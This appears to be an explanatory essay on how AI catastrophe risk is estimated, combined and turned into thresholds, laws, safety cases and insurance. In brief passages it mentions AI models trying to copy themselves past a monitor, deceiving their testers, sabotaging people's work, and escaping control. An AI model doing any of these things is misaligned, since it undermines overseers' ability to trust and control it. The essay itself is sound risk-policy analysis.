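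## Ways to express ignorance without a single probability

A survey answer of 10% could come from someone who has weighed a lot of evidence on both sides, or from someone who has almost none and picked a reasonable-sounding number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to show how much evidence their answers rest on. Lohn borrows evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, which measures the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it.

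### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one face is known to have a star, so your belief in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Two faces are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence against it doesn't rule out, is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, your probability estimate is 1/3.

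An expert assessing a catastrophe divides a total of 1 among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. In the die example, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C/(C + N).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group started with a median of 25%. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both report 25%. The first thinks the evidence is complete, so a government would have to plan for a 25% chance and further research would be pointless. The second has almost no evidence either way and considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible. That expert would probably recommend research, since almost any finding could change the 25% substantially.

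The institute's two groups might even have had the same degree of belief in a catastrophe. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the skeptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the case against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but the groups' reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for a catastrophe. The concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent creatures driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

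The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the method. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's rule gives a probability of 100%. Another common rule splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives about 50%. But it also gives about 50% for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where Lohn's rule gives 25%. The triplet is more informative than either probability, but it doesn't determine which one to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

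### Combining two witnesses

In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness provides no information, so the 20% chance that Mrs. Peacock is unreliable is not evidence that Mustard is innocent. Dempster's rule assumes that the witnesses' reliabilities are independent and multiplies the probabilities for each of the four combinations of reliable and unreliable witnesses.

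| | Scarlett reliable (75%) | Scarlett unreliable (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Peacock reliable (80%) | Contradiction: 60% | Mustard did it: 20% |
| Peacock unreliable (20%) | Plum did it: 15% | No information: 5% |

Only one person committed the murder, so the witnesses can't both be reliable. The rule removes the 60% assigned to that case and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 40%. This gives a belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did, with 0.125 unassigned.

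Yager's rule counts the contradictory 60% as ignorance instead, which gives 0.2, 0.15 and 0.65. Dempster's rule makes sense if the jury trusts the reliability figures, but Yager's is better if such a large contradiction makes the jury doubt them.

For AI risk, the rule for combining experts' answers can matter less than how the analyst interprets those answers. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts, one 15% and the other 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen, and combines their answers in several ways.

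| What the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Counts it as certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Counts it as certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but treats each expert as only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but treats each expert as only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

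The combined belief varies more than tenfold even though the experts' two numbers stay the same. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts for a probability and also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each give [0.15, 0, 0.85], their combined belief is 80%. That is reasonable if each has different evidence, but if all ten have read the same paper, the belief should stay at 15%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average. It combines beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06 into 0.052.

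### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy logic, devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, describes two doctors who diagnose the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. Multiplying their probabilities puts 99.99% on pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other and 0.01% on the pair in which both diagnose a tumor. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory pairs and scales the remainder up to 100%, so the tumor becomes certain even though each doctor gave it a probability of only 0.01.

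Multiplying ordinary probabilities in the same way has the same effect. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, so the tumor is the only illness that neither ruled out. The answer would be right if doctors never ruled out an illness by mistake, but they sometimes do. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the main diagnosis to ignorance, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumor 1.5%. The simplest fix is therefore never to let an expert rule anything out completely, though it is worrying that such a small change in the inputs changes the result so much.

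Other repairs replace Dempster's rule. Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which discards the doctors' agreement that a tumor is unlikely. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and assigns 98% to "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them. *Zadeh Example* gets the same result with Dempster's rule by restructuring the problem as a small network.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine two sources like Zadeh's doctors, and write that its output clearly invalidates Dempster's result. A circuit can show that another way of combining evidence is physically possible, but not that it is right for diagnoses. Brodzik and Enders, in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe conflicting evidence for which the rule's results differ from the corresponding probabilities. Lohn acknowledges that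 the rules can produce strange and varied results and calls this an important shortcoming. An analyst who combines AI experts' judgments should at least report how much they contradicted each other, because Dempster's rule removes that information.

### Ranges that leave a choice open

An imprecise probability is a range instead of a single number. Its lower end is the most you would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, and its upper end is the least you would accept to sell that bet. The person in the previous section who would pay at most 1 cent for a bet on an AI catastrophe but sell it for no less than 10 has a range of 1% to 10%. For the die, the range runs from belief to plausibility, or 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility don't always bound a probability after an analyst has combined conflicting sources.

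A range of probabilities can fail to settle a decision. Suppose officials are considering a $1 billion safeguard against a $100 billion disaster and know only that the disaster's probability is between 0.1% and 25%. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of between $0.1 billion and $25 billion, so it is worth buying at the top of the range but not at the bottom. If the range were 2% to 25%, the safeguard would be worth buying throughout, and nobody would need to resolve the disagreement about the probability.

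Officials who must decide could act on the worst end of the range. But then only the upper limit matters, and whoever sets it effectively makes the decision.

A standard objection to imprecise probabilities uses two bets. One pays you $3 if an event happens and costs you $2 if it doesn't. The other pays you $3 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $2 if it does. If your range for the event is 20% to 70%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so you may refuse both. Yet taking both would earn you $1 whatever happened, and anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. You could avoid this problem by evaluating the bets as a pair, but only if you know that both will be offered.

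Analysts can also calculate with ranges by multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together. This doesn't assume the factors are independent, but the resulting range is often so wide that few decisions would be the same at both ends.

### Actions that work under many assumptions

Robust decision-making starts from the possible actions instead of a forecast. The analyst calculates how each action would turn out under many models of the future, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and tries to improve it. The aim is to find an action with acceptable results in as many of the models as possible, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

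The table gives invented total costs, in billions of dollars, for three ways a developer could handle a model that is good at cyberattacks.

| | Little danger | Moderate danger | Severe danger | Severe danger, and defenders can't prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Release after a head start for defenders | 3 | 5 | 20 | 900 |
| Never release | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

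One common test is to compare actions by their regret, the difference between an action's cost and that of the best action under the same model. In the first three columns, the head start costs at most $3 billion more than the best action, while releasing now can cost $80 billion more and never releasing $30 billion more. Adding the last column reverses the result, because the head start can then cost $870 billion more than never releasing.

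Whether to include the last column depends on how probable the analyst thinks it is. If the other three columns are equally likely, the head start has a lower average cost than never releasing as long as the last column's probability is below about 2%. The method can let the analyst put off assigning probabilities until they know which assumptions matter, but it doesn't always remove the need to assign them.

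*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) mentions robust decision-making and imprecise probability as useful when knowledge is very limited. It leaves both out of its main comparison, which covers methods that risk managers commonly use.

Touzet and colleagues propose an AI policy with a similar aim, combining firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. They found this combination in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. For instance, a guarantee that an AI system can't reach a power grid's controls would protect the grid whether the chance of the system trying is one in a million or one in ten. They don't compare policies under different models, as a full robust analysis would. They also admit that current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees, and call for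 research into systems that developers can prove safe.

### How much analysis a decision needs

Many decisions need none of these methods. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treating uncertainty and discusses when the most thorough one is worth using. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the analyst works out | A decision it could support |
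|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | Removing an AI agent's access to a database it doesn't need |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | Letting an agent work on a copy of the database that the company can afford to lose |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit on the loss | Deciding how much backup capacity to buy |
| 3 | A best estimate, such as the average | Comparing the cost of a fraud filter with the fraud it prevents |
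| 4 | A curve giving the probability of each level of loss or more | Deciding how much money to hold in reserve |
| 5 | A family of such curves, which separates chance from ignorance | Deciding whether to pay for research before acting |

Level 0 is enough when a precaution is cheap and obviously worthwhile. Level 1 helps little with extinction, because the worst case is the same for every policy that leaves any risk. Level 2 ranks dangers poorly, because a higher upper limit doesn't imply a higher average.

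Touzet and colleagues consider the higher levels critical for high-stakes decisions about AI. They present the levels as ways to reduce uncertainty, but an analyst who moves from Level 3 to Level 5 without new evidence only describes the uncertainty more fully, by drawing a family of curves. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues don't quite reach Level 4 because they leave out how much damage varies from year to year.

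### Can a probability distribution represent ignorance?

A Bayesian could reply that Level 5 already serves the purpose of belief and plausibility by spreading degrees of belief over the possible values of a probability. For the die, they would assign a probability to each possible number of stars on the unseen faces. This gives a distribution over the chance of rolling a star that runs from 1/6 to 4/6, and its average is the Bayesian's probability of rolling one.

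A probability distribution over the risk can inform some decisions that a single number can't. Suppose two officials both give a $100 billion disaster a 2% chance. One knows that the risk is exactly 2%, while the other sees a 90% chance that it is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. If a perfect safeguard costs $1 billion, both should buy it. But a study that could reveal the true risk would be worthless to the first official and worth up to $0.9 billion to the second, because there is only a 10% chance that it would show the safeguard is needed. The distribution captures this difference without evidence theory.

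A single probability is harder to justify when there is too little evidence to choose a distribution. If you know only that a probability lies between one in a million and 1, spreading your belief evenly over that range gives an average of 50%. Spreading it evenly over powers of ten, so that one in a million to one in 100,000 gets as much weight as one in ten to 1, gives an average of about 7%. Both seem like reasonable ways to describe ignorance, but a safeguard that would prevent all the damage and costs a fifth as much as the damage is worth buying at 50% and not at 7%. Reporting the range avoids this arbitrary choice but doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard.

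The two approaches can disagree even when a Bayesian can easily choose a distribution. Suppose a developer can use only one of two safeguards. Long testing has shown that the first fails 5% of the time. The second is new, and its failure rate is between 0% and 8%. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over that range expects the new one to fail 4% of the time and chooses it. Someone who goes by the worst end of the range chooses the tested one. With many small deployments, the Bayesian choice is probably better, because the developer can switch back if the new safeguard does badly. If the first failure could be catastrophic, there may be no chance to switch, and the choice depends on whether the developer is willing to accept a higher expected failure rate to avoid the possibility of an 8% one.

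## How risk estimates are used in thresholds, laws and insurance

The US Federal Aviation Administration decides how large a chance of disaster is acceptable for aircraft makers. Under its rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

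A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and harm above which nobody should develop or deploy a system. AI developers have instead mostly set limits on what their models can do, and recent laws on advanced AI mostly require them to explain and publish those limits.

### Where other industries got their numbers

The aviation figure comes from a calculation in regulators' guidance. From accident records, regulators estimated that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all its system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of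 the limit, which is one per billion flight hours.

Nuclear regulators often use two limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the British ones. A plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under American safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face.

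Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. British regulators accept 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators consider even 1 in a billion unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. An AI regulator who copied a limit from another industry could therefore choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

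Engineers can use a limit on accident frequency to calculate how reliable a safeguard must be. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and the limit is one accident in 10,000 years, the safeguard may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Industrial standards group such requirements into four safety integrity levels, and this one is on the border between the two strictest. An AI model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests is on the border between the two weakest. That assumes nobody rewords a request and tries again, which would make a harmful answer more likely.

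### Limits on capability, and how risk could inform them

The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks describe what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's framework puts a model at its "High" level for cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, which a developer can test. But the threshold is the same whether thousands of criminals can use that ability or only a few vetted security companies can, even though the ability is more dangerous in the first case.

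Koessler and her co-authors, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much harm is too much. It would then build a risk model that connects capabilities to harm, and look for the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. That capability would trigger extra safeguards to bring the estimate back down. Developers already consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but Koessler and her co-authors think developers mostly ignore how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

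They argue that measuring harm in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, helps a developer be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They add that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder to look at an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

However, they don't trust current estimates enough to base a decision on them alone. For instance, exceeding a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or run more tests, without automatically stopping a release. They also worry that companies would produce low estimates to stay under the limit. One of their remedies is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the total estimate. Each assessor would have to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, because otherwise the total could be too low.

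For harms that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much AI increases the risk, measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. The same percentage rise would mean far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people. But the measured increase depends on the baseline. If five companies release equally dangerous models and each compares its own with a world that already contains the other four, each can report that its model adds almost no risk.

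### From a tolerated total to one scenario

Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 billion a year in expected damage from cyberattacks that a new AI system makes possible. The developer has modeled only one scenario, ransomware attacks on hospitals. In this invented example, it estimates that the system would add $10 million a year in damage if it reaches Level 1 on a hacking test, $40 million at Level 2, $150 million at Level 3 and $600 million at Level 4.

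To use the regulator's limit, the developer has to assume what share of the total risk comes from hospital ransomware:

limit for the scenario = tolerated total × the scenario's share of total risk

| Assumed share | Limit for hospital ransomware | First level over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | Level 4 |
| 10% | $100 million | Level 3 |
| 2% | $20 million | Level 2 |

The developer could therefore release a Level 2 system without further safeguards if the share is 10%, but not if it is 2%, because $40 million in hospital damage would then imply $2 billion in total. The share also matters if the limit is a probability. For a single attack costing $10 billion, the highest yearly probability allowed is 1% if the share is 10% and 0.2% if it is 2%.

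The hospital model can't be used to estimate its share of the total risk, because that share depends on all the scenarios that nobody has modeled. SaferAI's researchers, for example, started with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method and modeled nine scenarios. A developer that wants to release its system has an incentive to assume that its few scenarios cover most of the risk. The share may also fall as AI improves, because a more capable system can make new kinds of attack practical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying only on probabilistic assessment may focus attention on dangers that can be given meaningful probabilities. The calculation would then omit the other dangers, unless the developer set the share low enough to allow for them.

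A regulator can assign the share instead of estimating it, as aviation regulators did with their 100 failures. For rocket launches, the FAA used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with almost no risk from toxic gas or the blast could now have over three times as much risk from debris. Both kinds of limit require a nearly complete list of dangers, which is much easier to write for a rocket than for a general-purpose AI system.

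### Who should choose the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and AI safety organizations are choosing how much risk everyone else must accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and their paper is mainly about military uses of AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and representatives of the public should decide which are acceptable. They argue that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks has let AI companies take over that decision and weaken established safety standards.

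They also think the companies measure the wrong thing. Safety engineers assess how a particular system might fail in a particular setting, such as a targeting aid on a battlefield, and a test of general abilities can't show that.

The objection about who decides is persuasive, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits. But Starr himself recommended limits for nuclear power, with an upper bound of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of 1 per 100 million. The arbitrary 100 in the aviation calculation didn't come from a public debate either. Regulators adopted these numbers and remained answerable for them, which is perhaps the more important safeguard.

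Companies still choose risk limits while a democratic decision is pending. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer that sets no explicit limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't tell what it is. If developers published the limit as a number, legislators could at least reject it.

The criticism of capability tests applies best to systems with a fixed use. A developer that releases a general-purpose model to millions of people can't assess every setting in advance, and some of the worst misuse would happen in settings the developer doesn't know about.

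### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for risk assessment. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

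According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company that signs the Code has to analyze each systemic risk in five ways:

- Measure 3.1: gather information that doesn't depend on the model.
- Measure 3.2: test the model.
- Measure 3.3: model the risk.
- Measure 3.4: estimate the risk.
- Measure 3.5: monitor the model after release.

Under Measure 4.1 the company then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

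The Code doesn't require a numerical probability. Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate of the harm's probability and severity, but the company may give it in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". Under Measure 4.1, companies define tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do. Under the Code, companies also state when they expect their models to reach the next tier, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that the answer "may" be a probability distribution. Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art risk modeling, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't define the state of the art and experts don't agree on it.

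California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). The law sets these thresholds for severity but no probability above which a risk becomes material.

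Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The thresholds in the law are for capabilities, and each developer writes its own, so Jackson and colleagues go too far in presenting the law as part of a move toward measurable risk thresholds and away from purely qualitative descriptions of capabilities.

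The definition also leaves out much of what risk models estimate. A thousand ransomware attacks that each cost $2 million don't count, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes someone's control, so an attack by a gang that closely directs an AI assistant probably wouldn't count, however much damage it did. A developer with a good estimate of yearly cybercrime losses could therefore still need a separate model for the risk covered by California's definition.

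New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. Like SB 53, it makes companies describe how they manage the risk but does not set a maximum probability.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may discourage companies from publishing numerical estimates, because critics can challenge "1 in 10,000" more easily than "low", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

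### What developers publish

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the cybersecurity thresholds that leading companies had published by January 2026. The companies expressed all of them in words rather than numbers.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
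| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Letting a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningful help for less skilled attackers in carrying out highly destructive attacks |

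Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which an analyst can calculate. However, it gives no amount, so nobody can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, and also gives no probabilities. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but had not set thresholds for it.

Capability levels are easily confused with risk thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, called its capability levels "risk thresholds". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they state how much risk they tolerate, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage. One company assigned risk scores but received a zero because it never said which score would be too high.

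In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version in the table with a policy that relies on periodic Risk Reports. In an earlier pilot report, the company had assessed the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, and judged it very low but not completely negligible. Like other verbal estimates, this leaves readers to guess the probability, which anyone with a lower tolerance for risk than Anthropic would need to know.

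System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain many percentages. Most are test results, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused. These results are inputs to a risk estimate, but they are not probabilities of harm.

### How confident can a safety case be?

Some companies have begun to support their judgments with safety cases. In other industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. The main claim rests on smaller ones, which might include "the monitor detects attempts to copy the model" and "staff respond to its alarms in time".

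Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have changed the meaning of "safety case". A safety case should show that a system meets an existing limit, but Google DeepMind's framework describes using a safety case to set a target. They also object to claims such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies don't define the words or say what probability would be low enough.

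Several research teams have tried to assign probabilities to the smaller claims in a case and combine them into a level of confidence in the main claim. Murray and colleagues note that this is difficult because high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true, 99% confidence in each justifies only 82% confidence in the conclusion. Reaching 99% would take 99.95% confidence in every claim.

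The claims are unlikely to be independent, because a model that deceives its testers could make many of them false at once. The overall confidence could be anywhere from 80%, if no two claims could fail together, to 99%, if they would all fail together. Dependence is a bigger problem when a case supports one claim with several arguments, because the arguments may all fail for the same reason, as a reactor's spare pumps can.

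As with the collider calculations, most of the risk may come from the chance that the case is wrong. If a developer is 95% confident in a case for a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the case were wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year.

Murray and colleagues think their method can support confident claims because it carries ranges for every factor through to the result. However, the ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility of a missing scenario or a wrong formula. Jackson and colleagues suggest a more modest role for a risk model, which is to provide pathways and estimates as evidence for a safety case. The safety case would still need an argument that the model had left out nothing important.

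### What insurers can price

Insurers lose money when they underestimate losses, so the policies they sell are evidence of which losses they think they can estimate. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover that pays out when an AI system performs worse than promised. Errors in such systems are often frequent enough to count. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

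Insurers can also sell cover without knowing how bad the worst losses could be, by capping what they pay. The invented AI incidents in the section on past events each cost at least $1 million, and their costs follow a power law. The mean cost depended heavily on the tail exponent, α, and 50 incidents were too few to estimate α precisely.

| α | Mean cost per incident | Mean payout with a $10 million cap |
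|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | $34 million | $3.2 million |
| 1.2 | $6 million | $2.8 million |
| 1.37 | $3.7 million | $2.5 million |

The insurer's expected cost could vary ninefold within the ordinary error of the estimate without the cap, but varies by only about a quarter with it. The insurer can set a sensible price because the cap leaves the uncertain part of the loss with the customer or the victims. AI insurance therefore shows that somebody can estimate the frequency and cost of ordinary failures, but shows almost nothing about whether anyone can estimate a catastrophe.

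A shared cause of losses can make even capped policies hard to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies use the same AI model and one flaw causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

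An insurer might exclude a loss because it has no idea of the probability, or because it knows the probability exactly but is too small to pay the claims. The policy wording looks the same either way, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a risk can't be quantified.

Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not cover the worst cases. Since 1957, American law has required insurance for nuclear reactors and limited the industry's total liability. When insurers began excluding terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to share the losses. Neither arrangement required an agreed probability of the worst event. The proposal to have underwriters price imagined AI catastrophes is more demanding, because they would have to estimate frequency as well as cost.

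### Who should build and check the risk models

Laws and thresholds that depend on risk estimates need one party to produce the estimates and another to check them. Jackson and colleagues discussed how to arrange this with 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Some participants thought that developers should have to build at least the basic risk models because they know their systems best, and that outside evaluators should use independent information to test and extend those models. The same organization should not help a developer with its model and later audit it. Participants mentioned insurers and product-testing laboratories as partial precedents.

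Models of catastrophic risk are difficult to check because the catastrophes have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Evaluators can still test parts of a model. If a model predicts that an AI system will double the share of novice hackers who complete a task, evaluators can measure that share in a controlled trial. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether it changes the result, or compare several models built on different assumptions. The same safeguard may reduce damage most in two models even if their estimates of total damage differ.

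That kind of agreement is enough for choosing a safeguard but not for showing that a system is under a risk threshold. Workshop participants thought that many current risk models may give only lower bounds, because they leave out some scenarios. A lower bound above the threshold is still a good reason to stop, but a lower bound below the threshold is only weak evidence that the risk is under it, since the missing scenarios could make up the difference.

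The participants also discussed a body like the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, to compare independent models and report on them. Jackson and colleagues warn that governments have put political pressure on the IPCC and that AI companies would have strong reasons to favor low estimates. Outside checks also require companies to share information that could help attackers or expose the companies to lawsuits. Workshop participants suggested giving the most sensitive details only to trusted organizations, legally protecting anyone who reports a danger in good faith before there is a fix, and setting up a neutral place to report problems, like the system NASA runs for aviation.

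The participants disagreed on how often to update a risk model. Most thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt reviews in addition to scheduled ones. This would require a list of every assumption in the model, with the evidence for it, and somebody with the access and authority to notice when an assumption stops being true. Participants worried that risk modeling and AI testing already had too few resources to keep up.
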